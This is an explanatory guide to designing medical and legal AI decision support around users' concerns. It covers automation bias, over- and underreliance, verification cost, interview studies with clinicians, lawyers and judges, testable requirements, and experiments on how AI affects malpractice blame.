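# Designing medical and legal decision support AI around its users' ethical concerns and cognitive limits

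## What decision support systems do and who uses them

A decision support system is software that gives information or advice to a person who still makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to read scans, estimate which patients are likely to get worse and answer doctors' questions about treatment. Lawyers and courts use them to find cases, sort documents and draft text. In some criminal courts, judges deciding on bail see a computed estimate of whether the defendant will return for the hearing. Some of these systems use a fixed statistical formula, while many newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text. The end user is the doctor, nurse, lawyer or judge who works with the system. The patient, client or defendant affected by the decision rarely sees the software.

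### What the system puts in front of the user

The simplest output is a score. Many US health systems run a formula over their patient lists to pick out people for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites an industry estimate that such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year. In law, risk assessment instruments score how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. Scores are quick to read but hard to question. The developers of one commercial health score used past spending as a proxy for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, the formula passed over many Black patients who needed help. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have detected this.

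Some decision support systems mark images to show the user where to look. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the live video. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and in 40.4% when they did not. Law has few images to mark, and the nearest equivalent is technology-assisted review, software that searches a large set of documents for the ones a party has to hand over to its opponent. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, points out that lawyers can quantify how much such software misses because the set of documents is fixed.

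Some decision support systems interrupt their users with alerts. In a trial included in Sánchez's review, software that spots a blocked artery on a scan and messages the team cut the time to treatment by about 11 minutes at four stroke centres. A lawyer's equivalent is a citation checker, which flags references in a brief that may be false. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) presents a benchmark for such checkers. The AI agent in that study also found citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed with state supreme courts before LLMs existed.

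Other systems recommend an action, or something close to one. Mammography software may propose a grade on the scale radiologists use for breast images, and the grade largely determines whether the woman has a biopsy, another scan or nothing further. In some US courts, the sheet that reports a defendant's risk score also recommends conditions of release.

LLMs have made two more kinds of output common. The first is a researched answer, where the user types a question and gets a few paragraphs with sources. Doctors have OpenEvidence, which draws on the full text of the JAMA medical journals and, by the company's estimate, is used daily by 40% of US doctors (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). Lawyers and judges have similar tools in the Westlaw and Lexis research services. The second is a draft. "Ambient" tools listen to a consultation and write the doctor's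 note. *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026) describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI to build case timelines and draft rulings. It also describes a pilot of a tool named Learned Hand at the Los Angeles County Superior Court.

### People who answer for the result

Clinicians, lawyers and judges take advice from software when making decisions that can affect someone else's life or freedom. They have little time to make these decisions and are personally responsible for them.

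*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites an observational study in which physicians spent 49.2% of the office day on records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients, then another hour or two on records in the evening. A design that adds two minutes per case would add to the workload of people who already take work home. Courts are also short of time. Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes backlogs from a shortage of judges and support staff.

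Users in both professions are personally accountable. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule under which anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing certifies that they have reviewed it carefully, and the court may sanction them if they have not. Williams cites a database that lists more than 2,200 incidents of AI-invented material in legal cases. PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that judges have also been affected, with two acknowledging in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that turned out to contain errors. In medicine, the body that handles negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article that Sánchez cites.

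Sánchez quotes an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people in the United States each year. That figure covers medicine in general, with or without AI, so it is also the best argument for decision support, because it reflects how many mistakes unaided professionals make. In law, a wrong bail decision can put someone in jail for months, and a badly researched brief can lose a client their home or business and end the lawyer's career.

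Most research on how people use AI advice has not studied medical or legal professionals. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that measured whether people followed AI advice at the right times. In 20 of them, the participants were novices.

### The basic concepts

**Trust and reliance.** Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance means acting on its advice. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and circumstances then determine whether the person acts on that intention. Trust therefore doesn't always predict reliance. A doctor may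 trust a risk score but not open it on a busy night, and a lawyer who distrusts a research tool may still paste its answer into a brief that is due in an hour. Designers who only ask users how much they trust the system will misjudge whether these two rely on it.

Lee and See also describe well-placed trust as trust that matches what the system can do for each of its functions (trust calibration). A lawyer might reasonably trust a tool to summarise a contract but not to find the controlling case.

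**Overreliance and underreliance.** Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, as when a radiologist accepts software's mistaken grading of a breast scan as harmless. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when she orders a biopsy even though the software correctly graded the scan as harmless. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is hard because the user doesn't know at the time whether the advice is right. Frequent agreement with an accurate system is weak evidence of appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts everything from software that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time but will catch none of its errors.

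**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system gave no warning, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction although other information contradicts it.

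In Skitka's first experiment, eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an automated monitor that prompted them. The monitor gave no prompt at six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 among students without it. At six other events the monitor gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the monitor was not. Still, students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The same pattern recurs in medicine and law, where decision aids improve people's average performance but make them do worse when the aid fails.

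Experience only partly protects users from being misled by wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers graded 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have. Wrong suggestions would likely lower accuracy in a real clinic too, but probably by a different amount.

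**Workload** is the mental effort and time a task demands of the user. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand and time pressure. AI does not reliably lower workload. Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals and found that tools that write the consultation note reduced effort, though this evidence comes from a few studies of volunteers who adopted the tools early. Results for imaging software and other decision support were mixed, and workload rose in some studies.

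Decision support can also reduce workload without improving decisions. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* discusses a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They reported less effort and more confidence with the AI, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

**Verification cost** is the time and effort a user needs to check whether a piece of advice is right. It may be the most useful of these ideas for designers because it suggests a cause of overreliance that design can address. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 731 people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but people given them accepted fewer wrong answers on hard mazes, where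 following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Paying people more for accuracy also reduced overreliance. The researchers conclude that people who overrely often choose to, weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

Some kinds of output take much more work to check than others. A doctor can check a mark on a colonoscopy video by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it. Sánchez offers the untested hypothesis that this difference may explain why trials of marked images show clear benefits, while the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in that review does not. In that trial, 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4, now an old model, and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In law, the effort can differ within a single document. A lawyer can check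 in a minute or so whether a cited case exists, but Williams argues that the lawyer has to redo the research to find out whether the draft left out a controlling case.

### Where the concepts come from

This vocabulary came to AI from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and mostly from research on cockpits and industrial control rooms. Lee and See open with two crews that trusted automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take over as the autopilot flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Their example of the opposite failure is paper mill operators, some of whom refused to use automated controllers that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation*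 (1997), though this literature now mostly calls them overreliance and underreliance. A later review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not fix it.

### How many professionals use these systems

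In the American Medical Association's survey of nearly 1,700 physicians in early 2026, 81% used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. That figure includes a lot of paperwork, though. O'Reilly reports that 39% of physicians had AI summarise research and standards of care, 30% had it write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from the 1,738 US federal judges in their study population, in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. LawSites, a legal technology blog, reports further results from the survey. Asked what they use AI for, 50.9% of judges said they do not use it in their work, so the 61.6% probably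 includes some who have tried a tool once or twice. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%, while only 4.5% used AI to inform decisions and 1.8% to draft orders or opinions for filing. The response rate was 22.3%, so judges with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

Practising lawyers report much heavier use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its figure on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly, and that the share who use it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Both come from companies that sell information services to lawyers, and neither shows how much of this use involves legal judgement rather than tasks such as writing emails. Firms have been slower to set rules for AI than their lawyers have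 been to use it. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) summarises an industry survey in which 43% of more than 1,300 legal professionals said that their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans to write one.

### Why fixing one problem can worsen another

Making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance, but it has drawbacks. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. These steps, which are examples of cognitive forcing, reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted. However, participants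 gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that participants in the same experiment also followed correct advice less often, so some of the overreliance had turned into underreliance.

Those were lay people with nobody waiting for them. An extra thirty seconds per case is a greater burden for a radiologist with a hundred scans to read, who may well click through the extra step without thinking or stop using the software.

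Alerts raise a similar problem. A sepsis warning model installed in hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when researchers checked it, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Lowering the alert threshold would catch more cases but also interrupt staff with more false alerts, until they stopped looking. Rules about responsibility also have drawbacks. If a court makes lawyers verify every line of a generated brief, it settles who is responsible for errors, but the checking uses up much of the time the software saved.

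## Finding out what users worry about

Fixing one problem in a decision support system can worsen another, so designers need to know which problems matter most to the people who will use it. To find out, they can watch users work, interview them about a concrete case while showing them a mock-up of the system, sort the concerns that come up, and turn each concern into a testable requirement. Six recent interview studies, two with clinicians and four with lawyers and judges, show what such interviews find and where they fall short.

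### Watching the work

None of the six teams watched people at work. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, for which they interviewed 18 non-litigation lawyers (who handle deals and compliance rather than court cases) about how they check facts. How lawyers say they check facts may differ from how they do it when a deal has to close that night.

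An observer on a ward can time how long a prescription takes, count the interruptions and see which screens nobody opens. The timings can later serve as the baseline for a test, but observation doesn't reveal motives. An observer who sees a doctor consult a specialist before prescribing might assume the doctor is being thorough. One physician interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025; XAI means explainable AI) linked the habit to liability.

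Some work, such as judges' deliberations, is too private to watch, so the next best thing is to have people reconstruct it. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held three focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court, and began each hour-long session with how the judges work without AI. They turned the first group's account into a list of tasks, which the later groups corrected. This showed that judges in different courts can see the same task differently. For a county court judge, establishing the facts is the main part of the job and should be kept away from AI. Appeal judges, who work from facts a lower court has already found, find setting them out again tedious and would happily hand it over.

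### Interviewing with a concrete case

Mansi and Riedl asked ten physicians to imagine deciding on a drug dose at a large hospital, and showed them a mock-up of a patient record with an AI recommendation. They asked four questions: what would make the physicians confident about using such a system, what would not, what mistakes the computer might make, and what mistakes they and other physicians might make with it. The questions deliberately left out the law, so liability came up only when a physician raised it. Asking about "other physicians" probably helps too, since people find it easier to describe a colleague's mistakes than their own.

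The mock-up also showed that the physicians treated everything on the screen as "the AI", including information that the interviewers had told them did not come from it. This would probably not have come up through questions alone. One physician said that if the AI's reasoning left out a known drug risk, everything else on the screen would become suspect.

A mock-up can also narrow the conversation to what it shows. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) instead used descriptions of two invented patients in two group interviews with seven intensive care nurses and resident doctors in Bristol. The participants talked about much more than software. They said they need to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient, and that a shortage of beds elsewhere often delays a discharge. A system that reads only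 blood results and vital signs has neither piece of information. Group interviews let colleagues remind each other of things, though junior staff may hold back in front of senior ones. No consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, took part in these interviews.

Working prototypes take the most work of any option. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, used them instead of plain interviews because they wanted 22 legal professionals to think beyond their assumptions about what AI can do. One prototype greys out the less important words in a text instead of summarising it. Ten participants preferred this to an AI-written summary, and four preferred the summary. One lawyer called the greying "totally useless" because lawyers have to read every word. Prototypes also need realistic cases from the users' own field. The team had filled theirs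 with computer science papers, and the first participant's searches returned nothing that made sense to a lawyer, so the researchers showed everyone else demonstrations instead of a hands-on trial.

No form of interview is good at finding risks that users have never encountered. Mansi and Riedl told the physicians in their study that the system would change over time, but the physicians didn't mention that it could get worse at some cases while improving on average, a danger that worries some lawyers. A system that reads eye scans, for example, could get better overall as it learns but worse at spotting one variety of a disease. Designers therefore have to add known technical and legal risks to those the interviews find.

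### What clinicians, lawyers and judges said

People in every profession raised **responsibility**, but they feared different consequences. Physicians feared negligence claims. All ten physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study worried about physicians relying on the system without thinking critically, and eight mentioned accepting its recommendation automatically. Yet most also said they would disregard the system if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to liability. These predictions of overreliance and underreliance could both be right, because a doctor who has already settled on a dose may ignore the advice, while one who is too busy to form a view may accept it.

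One physician worried that if the system logged a doctor's rejection of its advice, a lawyer could later ask which guidelines the doctor had relied on and how well the doctor knew them. Earlier research that Mansi and Riedl cite found that physicians often misjudge their legal risk, but even a mistaken fear affects how a doctor uses the system. Experiments with mock jurors are a better guide to the actual risk than interviews.

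In Han and colleagues' study, 15 of the 18 lawyers said that even small AI errors are serious because lawyers are accountable for any false statement in their drafts. Some found that tracing the AI's citations took longer than doing the check by hand.

Judges worried more about public confidence than about lawsuits. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises one-hour interviews with 13 US judges in October and November 2025. All 13 used AI and agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, several treat AI like an intern and ask it only questions to which they already know the general answer. This makes its errors easy to spot, but gives these judges little help where they know least. Amy Cyphert, a law professor who studies judges' use of AI, warns in Axios' *May (A)I approach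 the bench?* (2026) that AI could damage public confidence in the courts, which is already at a historic low.

**Confidentiality** is mainly a lawyers' concern. In Han and colleagues' study, 14 of 18 participants raised it, and some black out client details by hand before uploading a contract. One of Swoopes and colleagues' participants pointed out that a leak could expose how a firm negotiates as well as what its documents contain. Nearly all of the 13 US judges mentioned privacy or security, while a UK judge thought the problem no worse than with an ordinary web search. Confidentiality hardly comes up in the two clinical studies, possibly because Mansi and Riedl's mock-up looked like a hospital record system, which already holds the patient's data. Doctors may still care about privacy.

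**Bias** worried both physicians and UK judges. Two of the ten physicians feared that the training data would not reflect the variety of patients or local conditions. One of them added that a system could learn from decisions that its own poor advice had shaped. The UK judges knew that AI can inherit bias from its data, but some also saw it as a remedy for bias. One argued that for minor offences, human sentencing is the bigger problem because each judge brings personal preferences to it. The practising lawyers said little about bias, perhaps because much of their work in these studies involved contracts and company records.

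**Independence** means something slightly different in each job. One intensive care doctor was uncomfortable with a system recommending an action, and wanted to see the data and then decide. The doctor also feared that a list of three options would lead doctors to overlook a fourth. Others said they would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". UK Supreme Court judges write their own judgments and regard the writing as part of the judging. They also value disagreement among five judges, which they didn't expect a single system to reproduce. Several of the lawyers worried about losing their own voice in a document.

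**Loss of judgement** came up in both medicine and law, usually as a worry about junior staff. A physician in training feared never developing clinical reasoning. A UK judge said that people who read only the AI's account of a case file would stop coming across the document that doesn't fit. These are predictions, and other kinds of study are needed to show whether people actually lose skills.

**Patients and litigants** were not interviewed by any of the six teams. The researchers heard about their interests only from professionals, so designers have to ask them separately. Three of the physicians worried that patients would suffer while doctors learned by trial and error when to rely on the system. UK judges said that losing parties accept the result more easily after a human has listened to them. They could imagine AI settling a £500 dispute over a used car, but not deciding whether to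 take a child into care. The US judges hoped that AI would help people without a lawyer, but feared that it would also overload the courts with long filings.

### Turning a concern into a requirement

Before writing requirements, it helps to sort the concerns by what could fix them. Interface design can't resolve some of them. For example, one lawyer told Han and colleagues that if a client forbids the use of AI, the firm has to comply however secure the system is. Other concerns change as people use the system. The physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study expected most problems while users were still learning the system, but thought that the habit of not applying one's own expertise would persist, so a single test in the first week would reveal little about that habit.

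Worries about responsibility need splitting further. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues argue in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* that moral responsibility requires both knowledge and control. A doctor who says she fears being blamed for the system's mistakes may mean that she can't tell when its advice is wrong, which a better display might help with. Or she may mean that she has no say in how the developer built it, which calls for an agreement about who is responsible for what.

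A testable requirement names the user, the situation and a measurable result. For example, one of Mansi and Riedl's physicians was concerned that they would default to the AI on a busy shift. A testable requirement for this concern is that doctors on a busy ward who receive a wrong dose recommendation still prescribe a safe dose as often as they would without the system. The comparison is needed because doctors also make dosing mistakes without AI. A requirement that "the system should discourage overreliance" would be too vague to test.

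In the interviews, nine of the ten physicians said they would start with the patient summary and look at the AI's recommendation last. The system could enforce that order by requiring them to enter a provisional dose before it shows the AI's recommendation. Because this step takes time, the requirement needs a time limit.

The pass mark comes from a simulated busy shift with seeded errors, which are mistakes that testers put into the advice on purpose to see whether users catch them. Suppose that 30 doctors use the system on 20 cases each, four of them with a seeded error, while another 30 handle the same cases without it. The design passes if three things hold:

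- In the seeded cases, the share of safe doses is at most five percentage points lower with the system than without it.
- In the other cases, doctors with the system prescribe more safe doses than doctors without it.
- The median time per case rises by no more than 15 seconds.

These figures are only illustrative, and a hospital would want stricter ones where a missed error could kill. The test is also too small. With 120 seeded cases per group, and if about 80% of doses are safe, chance alone could produce a gap of ten points. Telling a five-point gap from chance would take about four times as many cases. It is better to work out the sample size and set the pass mark before the test, when nobody has a disappointing result to justify.

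Other concerns from the interviews can go through the same steps. None of the studies set pass marks, so those in the table are also illustrative.

| Concern | Raised by | Requirement | Design option | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement in an AI draft becomes the lawyer's liability | Lawyers in Han and colleagues | Lawyers can trace every factual statement to its source | A link and a dated screenshot of the official record beside each statement | Lawyers catch 9 in 10 seeded false statements, in less time than checking by hand |
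| Client data leaves the firm's control | Lawyers in Han and colleagues and Swoopes and colleagues | No identifying detail leaves the firm without the client's consent | Run the system on the firm's own servers and block it for clients who refuse | None of 500 planted names and ID numbers appears in outgoing data |
| Doctors consider only the options on the list | Intensive care staff in Clark and colleagues | Doctors still find the best treatment when the system omits it | Show the supporting data before any options | In such cases, doctors choose the best treatment as often as colleagues without the system |
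| A logged rejection counts against the doctor in a lawsuit | A physician in Mansi and Riedl | The record shows why the doctor disagreed | A one-line reason field, with the guideline and its version already filled in | A hospital lawyer can explain the decision from the record in 19 of 20 cases, and the entry takes under 20 seconds |
| The judge never sees the document that contradicts the summary | UK judges in Solovey and colleagues | Judges still notice evidence that conflicts with the summary | Link each sentence to its page and list the documents that the summary leaves out | Judges with the summary find as many planted contradictions as judges who read the whole file |
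| The advice is worse for some groups of patients | Physicians in Mansi and Riedl | The system misses no more cases in one patient group than in another | Check it against the hospital's own past records and switch it off for groups where it fails | The miss rate in every group is within three percentage points of the overall rate |

### When users ask for the wrong thing

The main mistake at this stage is treating users' wishes as design instructions. Users are good at describing their own work and what they will have to answer for, but much worse at judging which features would improve their decisions.

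Explanations are the clearest example, since clinicians and lawyers both ask for them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed drug doses for patient cases on a computer, sometimes with AI advice and an explanation. How useful they said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports a similar mismatch among 19 intensive care physicians, whose ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at them. Users can also like an explanation without learning from it. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 34% of health professionals were more satisfied when they got an explanation, but 57% understood no better when and why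 the model goes wrong. A request for explanations is good evidence that users want to be able to judge the advice, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a given explanation lets them do so.

Giving users what they ask for could sometimes do harm. Several clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred explanations that fit the way they already think about a case. When the doctor and the system make the same mistake, such an explanation would make the mistake more convincing. One lawyer in Han and colleagues' study wanted a credibility score beside each fact, such as 99% for anything from an official website. Another complained that some public registers are not updated on time, so a missing entry may only mean that nobody has published it yet. A score of 99% would discourage lawyers from checking in those cases. The first lawyer needs a way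 to decide what to check first, and a score is only one option.

Users also contradict each other. In Swoopes and colleagues' study, one participant wanted a warning when a draft came too close to its sources, while two others pointed out that firms write contracts by reusing old language. A team that builds every requested feature ends up with a crowded screen and can't tell which features help.

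Users can praise a feature in demonstrations but still accept as many wrong recommendations in tests as they did before. To avoid building such a feature, an interviewer can respond to each request by asking about the last time something went wrong without the feature. The design team then writes the answer into the requirement and treats the feature as one design option to test against others.

### How far small samples go

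The six studies interviewed 82 people in total. Samples this small can reveal common concerns but give only a rough idea of how common they are. If half of all users share a concern, the chance that ten randomly chosen interviewees all lack it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If only one user in ten has the concern, the chance of missing it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If eight out of ten interviewed physicians mention a concern, the share of all physicians who have it could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, even if the ten were chosen at random. In an open interview, people may also have worries they don't mention.

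These samples weren't random either. Mansi and Riedl began with their own contacts and online messages, then asked participants to suggest others. Han and colleagues recruited in a similar way, and 13 of their 18 lawyers had no more than two years' experience. NCSC chose its 13 judges because they were early adopters. By contrast, more than a third of the federal judges who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues had never used any of the listed AI tools for work. Judges who avoid AI may have the strongest objections to it, but a study of early adopters leaves them out.

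A design team can correct some of this by setting aside a few interviews for people who refused the last system or stopped using it, and by including senior staff and those who work nights. A short survey of everyone who will use the new system can then show how common each concern is.

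## Dividing the decision and the responsibility

Clinicians, lawyers and judges worry about being held responsible for mistakes that software helped them make. Laws and contracts affect how justified this worry is, and so does an early design choice about how much of the decision the system takes over.

### Four roles for the system

A system can supply information, criticise a plan the user has already made, recommend what to do, or act by itself unless the user stops it.

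Software that supplies information leaves the reasoning to the user. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance for developers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a program that takes a patient's diagnosis and brings up the current treatment guidelines. The doctor has a lot of control, but she can't consider what the program fails to bring up. A lawyer whose search results leave out the controlling case is in the same position.

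Software that criticises a user's plan responds only if it finds a problem. In another of the FDA's examples, a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, and the software flags that the patient's potassium is low, which makes the drug more dangerous. The doctor still has to think for herself, because she must make a plan before the software can check it. But if no warning appears, she may take that as approval of the whole prescription, although the software checked only the potassium.

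A recommendation lets the user decide without first forming a view. She can always reject it, but how much control she has in practice depends on whether she has information about the case that the software lacks, and time to think about it. A doctor who has just examined the patient may have good grounds for rejecting a recommendation, but she has few when she is covering forty patients overnight and has never met most of them.

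Software that acts unless stopped leaves the user with only a veto, which may provide little control. A pharmacist with half an hour a day to supervise 300 automatic repeat prescriptions, for example, would have six seconds for each. In other cases the user doesn't know there is anything to stop, as when triage software puts a seriously ill patient low in the queue before any doctor has looked at the file. Document review software in law works in a similar way. Lawyers never open most of the documents it ranks as irrelevant, so they check a random sample instead.

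The software's role on the ward can differ from the one its manual describes. If doctors have no time to consider recommendations, they will accept nearly all of them, and the software in effect acts by itself. A user controls a decision only if she knows that the system has done something, has information from elsewhere to compare it with, has time to make the comparison, and can reject the advice without suffering for it. A design team can check these conditions for every function of the product, and different functions may need different roles. It makes sense for stroke software to message the team automatically, because brain tissue dies during a delay and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. The decision whether to operate on the clot cannot be undone, so the software should only make a recommendation.

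### Responsibility without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can end up taking the blame when the system fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame for not realising that a valve was stuck open. The light they relied on showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, leaving the crew to fly by hand, which automation had given them little chance to practise.

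Medical software can put doctors in the same position. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, worries about a system making a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may have no way to check the data the system used. Contracts can settle in advance who is liable. In an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

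Holding someone responsible for an error she could not have found is unfair and does little for safety. She can't prevent the next error, and the developer, who perhaps could, has less reason to try.

The main reply is that patients and litigants need a named person who makes the decision. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons, tell her something that isn't in the file, and complain about or sue her. A defendant can appeal against a judge's ruling. If responsibility is spread over a developer, a data supplier and a hospital's purchasing department, each can blame the others. People may also check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students on simulated flights. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made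 fewer automation errors than those who did not.

But accountability helped the students in these simulations by making them check accurate gauges, and it could not have helped if the faulty monitor had been their only source of information. The reply therefore holds where the named person has time and means to check the advice. Where she can't check it, naming her gives the patient someone to sue but little protection from the mistake.

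It seems fairer to divide responsibility by what each party can find out:

- The developer can test the software on thousands of past cases and knows what data went into it, so it should answer for the software's accuracy and for disclosing where it fails.
- The hospital, firm or court chooses the product and decides how many cases each person has to get through, so it should answer for whether users have time to check and whether the software works on local cases.
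- The user should answer for what she can see in the case at hand, such as a weight in the record that is obviously out of date.

Under this division, the patient still has one doctor to turn to. That doctor has to explain the decision, but doing so does not make her liable for every fault that contributed to it.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested how AI affects how much a doctor is blamed. In their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, US adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants) on a CT scan. The patient with the brain bleed was left with irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died.

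The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist had not used AI. In the other four, an AI system had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and participants either did or did not learn how often the AI is wrong. This error rate was the share of scans the AI calls clear that show a problem if it had missed the abnormality, and the share of its alarms that are false if it had found it. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

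| Version of the case | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, the share siding with the plaintiff was 17 percentage points higher than without AI in the brain bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025), the medical school's magazine, that missing an abnormality that AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI. An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection. The share siding with the plaintiff was six points lower than without AI in the brain bleed case and two points lower in the cancer case,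 and these differences could easily be chance.

Bernstein concludes in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that error rates "clearly reduced the perceived liability". The brain bleed results support this, with drops of 16 and 24 points. In the cancer case the drops were seven and six points, and with about 136 people in each group, differences of that size could be due to chance. An error rate may therefore not persuade a jury to side with a radiologist.

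The same group then tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how people judge a malpractice claim. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, 2026), 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly reported no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 74.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 52.9% did. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

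The patient fared no better with the second read, so participants were judging how careful the radiologist had been. Care also takes time. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that reading every scan twice lengthens the work while it lowers the legal risk. If the extra read takes one minute, a radiologist with a hundred scans needs another hour and 40 minutes a day. (Whether reading first without AI also improves diagnosis is a separate question, which belongs with the timing of advice.)

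Participants in these experiments read a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses argue about what a competent radiologist would have done and then have to agree on a verdict. The percentages therefore don't predict how often radiologists would lose in court. The differences between versions of the text are more informative, since only the AI's part or the radiologist's way of working changed.

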